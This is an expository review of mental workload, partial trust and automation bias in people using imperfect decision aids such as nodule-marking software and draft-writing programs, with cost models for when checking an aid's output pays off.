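# Mental workload and automation bias when users partly trust automated decision aids

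## Decision aids, mental workload and partial trust

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a diagnosis, an alert, a recommendation or a draft, and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include collision warnings in cockpits, programs that mark suspicious spots on medical scans, and language models that draft a letter for someone else to sign. Users partly trust an aid when they trust it too much to ignore it but too little to accept its output unchecked. They therefore have to check the output, which takes mental effort. Much of the research on decision aids concerns how much this effort burdens users, and when they fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid despite available evidence that it is wrong.

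### A radiologist and an imperfect aid

For example, a radiologist might check chest scans for small growths called nodules. An AI program reviews each scan before she does and circles anything it classes as suspicious. The scans are her raw data, the evidence she can examine independently of the aid.

Suppose she reads 1,000 scans in a month and 50 of them show a nodule. The program circles the nodule in 45 of these and draws nothing on the other 5, which are its misses. Of the 950 healthy scans, it leaves 855 unmarked and draws circles on 95, which are its false alarms. Its reliability, the share of cases in which its output is correct, is (45 + 855) / 1,000, or 90%.

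In this invented example, the program drew 140 circles, of which only 45 (about 32%) were correct. It left 860 scans unmarked and was right about 855 of them, more than 99%. Alerts are similarly less reliable than unmarked scans wherever the target is rare. "90% reliable" therefore describes neither accurately, and a user who relies on that single figure will expect too much of the circles and slightly too little of the unmarked scans.

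### Mental workload

Mental workload is the mental resources a task demands relative to those the person has available. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, adopts this definition, which amounts to a fraction:

workload = resources demanded / resources available

Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) collected 68 competing definitions of mental workload in *Human Mental Workload*, mostly built around a task, a person and the person's limited capacity.

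The fraction shows why workload differs from task difficulty. A nodule half hidden behind a rib is equally hard to see at nine in the morning and at four in the morning, but the radiologist has less mental capacity available at four. A trainee needs more mental effort than a specialist to read the same scan. A ringing telephone adds to the load without changing the scan. Usage varies, and Longo and colleagues use "complexity" for what is built into the task and "difficulty" for what the person perceives. An international standard, ISO 10075-1, makes a similar distinction. It calls the demands that reach a person from outside "mental stress" and their immediate effect on that person "mental strain" (Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues, 2026, *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*). Two people under the same stress can therefore experience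 different strain.

Workload reaches what researchers call the red line when demand takes up all of a person's mental capacity. Below that point, a person can meet extra demand by trying harder, without the work necessarily getting worse, but beyond it performance drops. Too little demand also causes problems. Rey-Becerra and colleagues interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy company, who described long stretches of passive monitoring in which their attention flagged, interrupted by network failures that brought more information than they could comfortably handle. They found the sudden switch from calm to pressure among the most exhausting parts of the job.

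The kind of mental resources a task uses may also matter. According to multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources, as do spatial and verbal thinking. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, since reading competes with watching the road. If the theory applies to the radiologist, a circle on the screen competes with the scan for her visual attention, and a spoken alert would compete less.

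### Three ways of measuring workload

Nobody can observe mental workload directly, so researchers ask people about it, test how much spare capacity they have, or record signals from the body.

The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at the US space agency's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to NASA, the overall score is a weighted average of ratings on six scales. Users fill it in during a task or immediately afterwards, as Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, notes in a survey of 550 studies. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. In the original procedure the user also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that mattered more to the task. The number of times a scale wins is its weight. The radiologist's answers after a shift might look like this:

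| Scale | What the user rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task took | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much bodily activity it took | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created | 60 | 4 |
| Performance | How well the user thinks the task went (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard the user had to work to perform that well | 65 | 3 |
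| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the user felt | 35 | 1 |

Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives a score of about 59. Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain average of the six ratings, known as the Raw TLX, which is 45 here. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, describe the raw version as the recommended one because later analysis found that the weighting added little. Readers comparing scores across studies still need to know which version each study used.

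The scores are also easy to over-interpret. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow workload along an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. They also cite two samples of people who only waited but still scored 12.0 and 14.8. The Performance scale runs from good to poor, while the other five run from low to high. Taylor (2026) found in *Tipping the Scales* that this reversal contributes to confusion and wrong answers.

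The questionnaire has a more specific weakness for studying decision aids, because it yields only one rating for a whole session. Ninety easy scans and one very taxing disagreement with the program may produce the same score as ninety-one moderately tiring scans. The rating also combines the effort of checking the program with the effort of reading the scans, which the radiologist would have had to do anyway. Only a comparison with a session without the aid can begin to separate the two.

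A secondary task measures spare capacity without asking people to rate their own workload. The radiologist might press a pedal whenever a tone sounds while she reads. If her responses slow down, the reading is presumably taking up more of her capacity, even when her diagnoses are as good as before. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) point out in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that reaction time is also a real quantity with a true zero. But responding to the tone adds to her workload, and few people in a hospital would accept the pedal. Longo and colleagues warn that secondary tasks can disturb the main task or change people's strategy, and that they detect only large changes in workload.

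Physiological signals can be recorded continuously without asking the user questions. As workload rises, heart rate tends to go up, pupils widen, and alpha waves, the brain's electrical activity associated with relaxed alertness, tend to weaken. All of these signals also respond to other things. Physical exertion raises heart rate, and pupils react strongly to light, which is a problem in a dark room with bright screens. Pupils also stop responding to workload once a person is overloaded.

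The three methods often disagree, which they should not do if they measure one thing. Matthews and colleagues describe research in which self-rated workload and readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. In some studies, harder tasks moved a signal in the opposite direction from the textbook one. The ratings also track performance poorly. Matthews and colleagues list ten measures of performance on attention-demanding tasks, including long watches for rare signals and simulated driving, and higher overall NASA-TLX scores went with worse performance on only four. They conclude that workload may not be a single quantity. They suggest either treating each measure as a practical predictor of outcomes such as errors, or working out which separate states the different measures reflect. Under either approach, a finding that an aid reduced workload is incomplete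 without knowing how workload was measured.

### Trust is an attitude, dependence a behaviour

Most of this research uses the definition from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), in which trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. The radiologist faces both conditions. She does not know whether a given circle is right before she looks, and if she judges it wrongly, a patient suffers and she is held responsible.

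Dependence is the behaviour of following an aid's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the user's attitude. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that forms from beliefs about the aid and feeds an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. A radiologist may trust a program but not use it because it takes too long to load, or distrust it but follow it anyway at the end of a shift, with forty scans waiting.

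Some researchers infer trust from behaviour, though Patton's review found the two only weakly correlated. People who tend to trust automation do not always supervise it less closely. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for less trusting people. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but say this needs more study.

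Patton, following the researcher Joachim Meyer, divides dependence on an aid that gives alerts into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance, in this narrow sense, means taking no action when the aid is silent. The radiologist complies when she orders further tests because of a circle on a scan, and she relies when she moves on from a scan because it has no circle. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. A sensible user of the program described above might well comply reluctantly but rely readily, so a single figure for her overall dependence would not accurately describe either habit.

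Researchers use the term "reliance" differently. Lee and See use it for dependence of every kind. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army study of 17 aviators, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) use it for the share of time the automation was switched on, and "compliance" for switching it on after a prompt. Two studies can therefore report opposite results for "reliance" without contradicting each other.

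### Three meanings of partial trust

The radiologist might rate her trust in the program as 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A middling overall rating like this is partial trust in the plainest sense. It is what most questionnaires can capture, but quite different states of mind can produce it.

Suppose two radiologists both rate their trust in the program at 6. One has used it for years and has noticed that it does well on nodules in the open lung and badly on those close to the heart, where blood vessels look much like growths. She would give it a 9 for the open lung and a 3 near the heart, and she averages the two when asked for one number. Her trust is selective, varying with the kind of case. Lee and See call this specificity, and distinguish trust that varies with the function the system is performing from trust that varies with the moment or the situation.

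Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced railway signallers in four British control centres who worked with Automated Route Setting, which sets train routes from the timetable. Signallers rarely switched the whole system off. They commonly disabled it over one section of track, or set a route themselves before the system could, and left it to run everything else. Balfe and colleagues class these interventions as disuse of the automation. That seems too harsh when the system would have chosen badly, since a signaller who steps in then has judged it correctly. In their questionnaire, understanding the system was the aspect of trust most clearly tied to signallers' behaviour, ahead of the system's reliability. This would be expected if trust in practice depends largely on knowing where the system performs badly.

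The other radiologist joined last week. She doesn't know where the program is strong or weak, so her 6 applies to every scan alike. She has compared ten of its outputs with the final diagnosis and found nine correct, while her experienced colleague has checked 1,000 and found 900 correct. Both have seen a 90% success rate, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for the newcomer and from 88% to 92% for her colleague. The newcomer's partial trust reflects uncertainty about how good the program is. One more wrong output would lower her observed rate to 82% but would barely change her colleague's. Lee and See argue that people may trust a system because of its track record, because they understand how it works, or because of the purpose its designers had in mind, and that trust based on only one of these tends to be volatile.

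The two women should behave differently despite their identical ratings. The experienced one can limit her checking to circles and blanks near the heart. The newcomer has no reason to skip any scan, and each check tells her something about the program as well as the patient. Researchers who recorded only the two ratings of 6 would see equal trust and different behaviour, and might wrongly conclude that trust had not affected how the women behaved.

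### When partial trust is correct

Partial trust may be the right final judgment of an imperfect aid. Calibrated trust matches the aid's reliability, both overall and from one kind of case to another. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust, and they give examples of the damage each can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

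The radiologist would be wrong either to accept all the program's circles unchecked or to ignore them. Accepting them all would send 95 healthy patients for further tests that month. Ignoring them would mean losing 45 correct circles, some of them around nodules she might have overlooked. A circle is right about one time in three, which justifies looking again at that spot but not doing anything more. It is less clear whether the blank scans justify a careful second look. About one in 172 contains a nodule, so the answer depends on how much harm a missed nodule does and how much effort the look takes.

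However, users whose trust matches an aid's overall reliability can still do worse than the aid. Patton describes a pattern called probability matching, in which people follow an aid about as often as it is right. Suppose the radiologist follows a 90% reliable program on 90% of scans and overrules it on the other 10%, with no idea which outputs are wrong. If the only answers are "nodule" and "no nodule", she will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 82%, compared with 90% if she followed the program every time. She does worse because most of the outputs she overrules are correct. To do better than the program, she has to find its errors, which requires either some knowledge of where it tends to fail or a look at the raw data.

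## Why partial trust makes checking costly

Checking the raw data takes time, so for each output the user has to decide whether to accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task herself. A simple model helps explain when each choice makes sense. Its numbers are invented for illustration, but several published models share its structure.

### Accepting, checking or working unaided

Suppose the radiologist's hospital buys a second program, which drafts the written report on each scan. Her choice depends on four quantities, the last three in minutes:

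- p is the chance, as she sees it, that the draft is right.
- m is the effort of writing the report unaided.
- c is the checking cost, the effort of finding out whether the draft is right.
- L is the loss if she accepts a wrong draft.

On average, the three options cost her:

accepting = (1 − p)L

checking = c + (1 − p)m

working unaided = m

The cost of checking includes a share of m because she discards the draft and writes the report herself whenever she finds an error.

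Let m be 10 minutes and c 4 minutes. Let L be 30 minutes, the time she later spends on phone calls and an amended report if a wrong draft gets through. Assume for now that her estimate of p is correct and that she makes no mistakes when she checks a draft or writes a report. If p is 0.9, accepting the draft takes 3 minutes of her time on average, checking it takes 5 and working unaided takes 10, so she should accept. If p is 0.6, the times are 12, 8 and 10 minutes, so she should check. If p is 0.3, they are 21, 11 and 10 minutes, so she should ignore the program.

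She should switch from accepting to checking at p = 0.8, where both cost 6 minutes, and from checking to unaided work at p = 0.4, where both cost 10. In general, checking is better than accepting if

(1 − p)(L − m) > c

and better than working unaided if

pm > c

The left side of the first condition is the chance of an error multiplied by what she saves by catching it. The left side of the second is the chance that the draft is right multiplied by the work a correct draft saves her. Checking is worthwhile only if each product outweighs the effort it takes.

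The range between 0.4 and 0.8 corresponds to partial trust. Its limits depend on the task as well as on her opinion of the program. If she lost only 20 minutes to an accepted error, the upper limit would fall to 0.6. She could then reasonably accept drafts unread at p = 0.75, although at the same p she needed to check them when an error lost her 30 minutes.

### Three effort curves

The costs above include the losses from accepted errors, but effort is only the time she spends deciding, checking and writing. The table gives effort in average minutes per draft and shows that how it changes with p depends on how freely and quickly she can choose.

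| Chance that the draft is right | Free choice | Free choice with two minutes of hesitation | Compulsory checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 45% | 9.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 13 |

If she is free to choose, her average effort is zero when p is above 0.8. It jumps to 6 minutes at 0.8, rises to 10 as p falls to 0.4, and stays at 10 for lower values. It can't go higher because she abandons the program once she expects checking and any rewriting to take longer than writing from scratch. Partial trust therefore takes more effort than full trust, but no more than having no program. The 10-minute limit applies only to the average. On a single scan she may spend 4 minutes checking, find an error and spend another 10 writing, and she may well remember those 14-minute cases best.

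A small improvement in the program can make her reports much worse, because she stops checking once its accuracy passes 0.8. When the program is right 78% of the time, she checks every draft and no errors get through. If an update raises the figure to 82%, she stops checking and 18% of her reports are wrong. By her own reckoning she is slightly better off, since her average loss falls from 6.2 minutes to 5.4.

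Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove similar results for a more general model. Their worker chooses how often to delegate a task to an AI system and how hard to check its output, and redoes the task after finding an error. The best choice is always manual work, delegation with checking or delegation without it, and a tiny difference in the worker's abilities can change which is best. The changes are abrupt because the worker's net benefit from delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated, so a worker who gains from delegating at all gains most by delegating everything. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that rose with the square of that share, the boundary between manual work and full delegation became gradual, but the three kinds of behaviour remained. They also found that a more capable AI system can reduce the value of some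 workers' output to their employer, because people who are poor at checking stop doing the work themselves.

The second curve includes time for hesitation. Suppose the radiologist spends two minutes deciding whether to check each draft when p is in the middle range, and no time when she fully trusts or distrusts the program. As p falls, her effort rises from 8 minutes just below 0.8 to 12 just above 0.4, then drops to 10. Only this curve of the three has a peak in the middle, and between 0.4 and 0.6 she works harder than she would without the program. She could avoid the peak by setting a fixed rule in advance, such as ignoring the program whenever p is below 0.6. That is difficult if the drafts differ so much that each needs its own decision.

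Under the third arrangement, the hospital requires her to check every draft. Her effort rises steadily as the program gets worse, from 4 minutes with a perfect program to 11 at p = 0.3 and 14 with one that is always wrong. It exceeds the unaided level only when p is below 0.4. Below that point she distrusts the program and would ignore it if she could, so it would be misleading to blame partial trust for the extra work.

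In all of these cases, the program adds to her effort if deciding and checking take longer than pm, the time that correct drafts save. This never happens to a user who can choose freely, decides instantly and judges the program correctly. Partial trust raises effort above the unaided level when the user hesitates or misjudges the program. For example, if she estimates p at 0.6 when it is actually 0.3, she will check every draft and spend 11 minutes on each.

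Workload can also rise while effort falls, if the time available shrinks faster. Suppose the hospital cuts the time allowed per report from 10 minutes to 7 when it installs the program. At p = 0.5 the radiologist needs 9 minutes on average, which is less than before but 129% of the time she now has. Either she works a longer day or she approves some drafts unread. In a version of their model with a limit on time or attention, Huang and colleagues found that some workers who would have done best by ignoring the AI system switched to accepting its output unchecked, because they no longer had the time or attention for manual work and were too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people reading AI-generated content and gives each reader a limited amount of effort, which every check reduces. The reader accepts, verifies or discards each item according to trust,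 the stakes of the subject and the effort left.

### Wrong beliefs and other people's losses

Real users seldom know p. If the radiologist puts it at 0.9 and the true figure is 0.7, she accepts every draft and expects to lose 3 minutes on each. She loses an average of 9, and checking would have taken 7. If she puts p at 0.7 and it is really 0.9, she checks every draft and spends an average of 5 minutes on each, when accepting them would have lost her only 3. A workload questionnaire at the end of her shift would probably pick up the unnecessary effort caused by too little trust, but not the errors caused by too much, which might not come to light for weeks.

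Users may also be slow to correct excessive trust. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated users who repeatedly choose between solving a problem alone, accepting an AI answer and verifying it. They learn whether the AI was right only when they verify. Accepting an answer unchecked gives them weaker evidence that is biased toward optimism, as when someone hears nothing more about an answer and assumes it was fine. In the radiologist's case, when her belief is above 0.8, she stops collecting the evidence that might lower it. A belief below 0.4 can also persist, because she no longer opens the drafts and won't notice if they improve.

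Biswas also let the simulated users see what their peers did. Seeing others accept answers unchecked made doing so more attractive. This influence raised an index of over-reliance, which counts unchecked answers weighted by how wrong they were, from about 0.30 to about 0.51. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how real people behave, but they suggest that checking may decline across a department even if nobody there has new evidence about the program.

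People who judge an aid's reliability correctly may still check too little, because they may not bear the whole loss from an error. In the example, the 30 minutes are the radiologist's own loss. If a wrong report also harms the patient and the hospital, and the total loss is equivalent to 100 minutes, accepting the draft is best overall only above p = 0.96. Between 0.80 and 0.96, she saves herself effort by accepting drafts that the others would want her to check. Huang and colleagues emphasise that this kind of over-delegation requires no bias or false belief. Training her to estimate the program's reliability more accurately would not help, since her estimate is already right. Giving her a larger stake in the outcome or paying her for the time she spends checking might help. Huang and colleagues analysed both remedies and found that the effects varied with the worker's abilities.

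### Imperfect checks and hidden errors

The assumption that checks find every error is the least realistic one. Suppose instead that a check finds a fraction d of them, and that the radiologist accepts the rest and bears the loss. Checking then costs

c + (1 − p)(dm + (1 − d)L)

If d is 0.8, the range of p in which checking is best shrinks from 0.4–0.8 to about 0.57–0.75. If d is below 0.6, checking is never best, and she should accept drafts when p is above two thirds and otherwise write her own reports. A mediocre check takes most of the effort of a good one but misses many of the errors, so someone who is bad at finding errors has less reason to check.

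Huang and colleagues illustrate this with one clinician's results on 38 chest X-ray cases. They counted a case as a success only if the clinician agreed with expert radiologists on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI system's output, and the system alone succeeded in 36.8%. Readings took an average of 172.5 seconds without the system's output and 116.8 seconds with it. Fitting their model to these figures, Huang and colleagues inferred that checking took 106.7 seconds, or 62% of the time for an unaided reading, and detected only about 9% of the system's errors.

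Checking was so slow and unproductive that the clinician would have done better to ignore the system, unless time mattered more than accuracy. However, nobody timed the checking directly. The figure of 106.7 seconds assumes that the clinician always began from the system's output. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model and do not claim that it validates the model. The result could also owe much to chance, because the exercise involved only one clinician and defined success very strictly.

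Some errors are much easier to see than others, so extra checking tends to bring diminishing returns. Suppose the radiologist receives 80 drafts, of which 20 are wrong. Ten have glaring errors, such as the wrong lung, that she can spot by skimming each draft for one minute. The other ten have subtle errors that only the full four-minute check reveals. Including rewriting and losses, the total is 600 minutes if she accepts everything, 520 if she fully checks everything and 480 if she skims everything. She therefore does best by skimming. A draft that passes the skim is likely enough to be right that a full check is not worth the time, so she accepts all ten subtle errors.

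Suppose the supplier then fixes the glaring errors. The program is now right 87.5% of the time, up from 75%, and she does best by accepting every draft unread. Her work on the 80 drafts falls from 180 minutes to zero, but the same ten subtle errors still reach her reports. An aid's reliability is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its errors will do, unless one also knows how easy they are to notice.

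### When checking costs nearly as much as the task

Checking also stops being worthwhile if it takes too long. With error-free checks, there is a range in which it is the best option only if

c < m(L − m)/L

In the example, the limit is 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If checking takes 7 minutes, the radiologist should switch directly from accepting drafts to writing her own once p falls below two thirds. Checking could still take less time than writing, but at every value of p either accepting or writing would be better overall.

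Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use this reasoning to account for an unexpected finding. Researchers had expected people to catch more of an AI system's errors if it explained its answers, but in most experiments explanations made no difference or made people more likely to follow wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that checking many of those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, people have to read a passage of text to judge an explanation of an answer about it. People would then be expected to skip the check and either accept the answer or work it out themselves. On this view, explanations should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

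*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people handle false answers from AI advisers, reports that cited sources make answers easier to verify, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Such an explanation would make users more likely to accept the answer unchecked, because they would be more confident that it was right and checking it would still take as much effort.

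Without checking, the user can only accept the recommendation or solve the problem herself, and some published models assume this from the start. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), a rational user accepts a recommendation when its expected value exceeds that of solving the problem, after subtracting the effort of solving it. In one worked case, a right decision gains one unit of utility and a wrong one loses one. The user always solves the problem correctly, but the effort takes away half a unit, so she should accept any recommendation with more than a 75% chance of being right. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) explicitly states the implication that people may rationally follow an AI system less accurate than they are, because the gain in accuracy from thinking for themselves isn't worth the effort. If the radiologist writes correct reports 95% of the time and has no way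 to check drafts that is worth the effort, she should accept them once p exceeds about 0.62.

Some outputs of a single aid can also take longer to check than others, as with the first program, which circles nodules. To check a circle, the radiologist looks at one spot. To check a scan without circles, she has to search all of it, as she would without the program. One unmarked scan in 172 contains a nodule. If a full search takes 10 minutes, searching the unmarked scans is worthwhile only if finding a missed nodule is worth more than 1,720 minutes, or about 29 hours, of her time. Many patients would say it is worth far more, since some nodules are early lung cancers. But she would then be doing nearly all the work she did before the hospital bought the program.

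### Expected value and optimal sampling

Engineers have long used expected-value calculations to decide how to divide work between people and machines. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provide a criterion for whether a human or an automated system should detect failures. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how common failures are. In a simple version that counts only the costs of errors, the expected cost per case for either candidate is

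(share of cases with a failure × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (share without one × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

The program that circles nodules makes 5 misses and 95 false alarms per 1,000 scans. Suppose the radiologist on her own would make 10 misses and 19 false alarms. The program is then the better choice if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, because it avoids 5 misses but adds 76 false alarms. The cost model for drafts leaves out this trade-off because it combines both kinds of error in p and gives them the same loss L. But it includes the option of checking, which a straight choice between human and machine does not.

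Some aids run continuously, so their users have to decide how often to look at them. *How often supervisor should sample* describes a way to calculate how long a process supervisor should wait between observations. It uses a form of Bayesian analysis to estimate, before an observation, how much the information is likely to improve the next decision. The radiologist's first condition for checking, (1 − p)(L − m) > c, applies the same idea to a single check.

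A rough calculation shows how the waiting time might depend on reliability. Suppose each look costs k minutes, the system fails f times an hour, and an unnoticed failure costs h minutes for every hour it lasts. With T hours between looks, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is k/T + fhT/2. This is lowest when

T = √(2k/fh)

If a check takes 1 minute, the system fails once in 50 hours, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed wastes 100 minutes, the supervisor should check once an hour. If the system fails only once in 200 hours, she should check every two hours, so a system that is four times as reliable needs half as many checks.

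Complacency means monitoring a system less than its known failure rate warrants. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures do not prove complacency, because someone who monitors the system as often as she should will still miss some. To show complacency, researchers need to work out the best rate of monitoring and show that people fell short of it.

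*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation in which participants performed several tasks, one of them automated. It assigns a cost to the way participants divided their attention. By this measure, people in earlier experiments who had consistently and highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. Their monitoring became more efficient with time, which counts against complacency as the explanation for their poor performance. The best strategy in this model was the same at every level of reliability, whereas in the rough calculation above it changes with the failure rate. The ideal amount of checking evidently depends a good deal on which costs the modeller includes, so any judgement that people were complacent is uncertain too.

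### Whether people weigh costs this way

One objection is that nobody calculates (1 − p)L before opening a draft. The radiologist has no figure for p and doesn't measure a missed diagnosis in minutes. Working out whether each check is worthwhile would also take effort, perhaps more than the check itself.

People also depart from the best strategy when experimenters make the costs explicit. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants tried to predict a fluctuating signal and paid for each sample they took. Their behaviour was suboptimal in several consistent ways. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis at Flinders University, covers experiments on how well people distinguish two kinds of stimulus with an aid's help. The aid improved their performance, but by much less than it could have if they had used its judgments efficiently. Presenting those judgments as confidence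 ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions did not solve the problem. Probability matching is also suboptimal, because under the cost model one option always has the lowest cost for identical cases with the same p.

The model can be made less strict by having simulated users choose at random, with better options more likely, as Biswas does. Their behaviour then changes gradually instead of switching at a threshold. Under such a rule, the radiologist at p = 0.75, who loses 7.5 minutes by accepting, 6.5 by checking and 10 by working unaided, might check 72% of drafts, accept 26% and ignore 2%. The exact split depends on how strongly a one-minute difference affects her choice. This version fits real behaviour more easily, but partly because it has an extra number to adjust.

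Vasconcelos and colleagues make a weaker claim about psychology. They suggest that people weigh effort against reward without being aware of it and settle for an adequate result. They predict only that people will choose an option more often when it takes less effort or offers more reward than the alternatives. In their maze experiments, over-reliance changed in the directions they predicted. Habit could produce the same pattern. After many fruitless checks, a radiologist may gradually stop checking without ever deciding to.

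Weak survey evidence supports the same conclusion. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had encountered unreliable, locally irrelevant or poorly supported answers, 91.5% said they verified what AI systems told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. The cost model predicts this difference if bad answers lower people's estimate of p. But people who check more also find more errors, so the causation may run the other way. The survey also covered only AI users, so it would have missed anyone who trusted AI so little that they had stopped using it.

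The cost model is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of a change than for locating a threshold. Even its account of direction is incomplete, because it treats following a wrong output as a way to save effort. A user may examine the raw data carefully and still see what the aid has led her to expect. The model can represent this only as a poor check and cannot explain why the check was poor.

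Its predictions about effort are easier to test because they differ in how effort changes as reliability falls. Effort should level off if users choose freely and decide quickly, peak at intermediate reliability if hesitating takes much effort, and keep rising if users have to check everything. An experiment that compares one good aid with one bad aid can't distinguish these patterns. Researchers would also need at least one aid of intermediate reliability, and a group working unaided to show where the ceiling on effort lies.

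## Workload measured with imperfect aids

Most experiments on this subject have compared only two conditions, either work with and without an aid or work with a good aid and a poor one, so they cannot show whether workload peaks in between. Researchers have also varied reliability much more often than trust. Users tend to trust unreliable aids less, but some trust them more than their reliability warrants and others less, so a result about reliability is only indirect evidence about trust.

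### Work with and without an aid

*Effects of cues in a binary categorization task on dual-task performance* (2016) describes two experiments on simulated quality control. Participants judged whether products were intact or faulty while they also performed a tracking task. In half of the blocks, cues helped them with the judgements. The second experiment also included two levels of tracking difficulty. In both experiments, participants' overall NASA-TLX scores were lower with the cues. They reported better performance and less frustration, but not less effort, possibly because they spent the time saved by the cues on the tracking task.

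The overall score can fall in this way because it includes ratings that have little to do with exertion. If the frustration and performance ratings each improve by 15 points and the other four stay the same, the Raw TLX falls by 5 points although the person is working just as hard. The ratings can also move in opposite directions. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) found that imperfect automation reduced the mental and physical demands of driving, but that automated speed control frustrated drivers more than manual driving did. Two aids could therefore produce the same overall score, one by making people less frustrated and the other by giving them less to do.

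Both of these results come from ratings, which may not match the load that other methods detect. In *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) had 16 people drive a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways with and without Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. Eight were experienced Autopilot users, most of whom used it daily, and the other eight had never used driving automation. They drove on Amsterdam's busy ring road and on a quiet, straight motorway, and completed the raw NASA-TLX after each drive. During part of each drive, they also did a secondary task to measure spare capacity, pressing a button when they heard a tone, every three to five seconds.

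The experienced users rated their workload about 23 points lower out of 100 with Autopilot than without it, while the newcomers reported almost no difference. Yet drivers responded to the tone 38 milliseconds more slowly on average with Autopilot on, with no significant difference between the two groups. The delay was 64 milliseconds on the ring road and 13 on the quiet motorway, although the difference between the roads narrowly missed statistical significance. These delays are small compared with the 240 milliseconds by which responses slowed while drivers were talking, but they suggest that workload was higher with Autopilot, contrary to the experienced users' ratings.

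Stapel and colleagues think boredom is unlikely to explain the slower responses, because drivers did not report feeling sleepier with Autopilot, their responses did not slow over time, and the delay was larger in busy traffic. They conclude that drivers underestimate how demanding attentive supervision is. They acknowledge that the experienced users, whom they recruited through a Tesla forum, may have expressed their general satisfaction with the car when they rated their workload. A safety instructor also sat beside every driver, and the researchers repeatedly told drivers to stay attentive. People who drive alone may supervise less carefully and have a lower workload as a result.

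The experiment varied only whether Autopilot was on, and Autopilot worked reliably throughout. On a standard trust questionnaire, experienced users scored 85% and newcomers 68%. The newcomers did not feel that the automation reduced their workload, as one would expect if low trust makes supervision harder. But they also had much less practice with it, and 16 drivers are too few to separate the effects of trust and practice.

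### The effort of watching

Supervising a reliable system can be tiring even when nothing goes wrong. In the 2008 article *Vigilance requires hard mental work and is stressful*, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that long watches are mentally demanding. Psychologists had once assumed that these tasks demanded very little and attributed lapses mainly to boredom. But people rate the workload as high and report more stress afterward. Blood flow in the brain also slows as detection declines during a watch, which Warm and colleagues took as a sign that sustained attention uses up mental resources. Stapel and colleagues draw on the same article to argue that a monotonous task can raise workload when drivers notice they are getting drowsy and make an effort to stay alert.

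The cost model for the radiologist's draft reports counts only the time spent on individual checks, so it omits the effort of staying ready to intervene. Someone who supervises a machine for an hour makes that effort even if they never need to step in. Workload may therefore remain considerable even with a highly trusted aid if the job requires continuous watching, but it can fall much further if the user may look away until an alert sounds.

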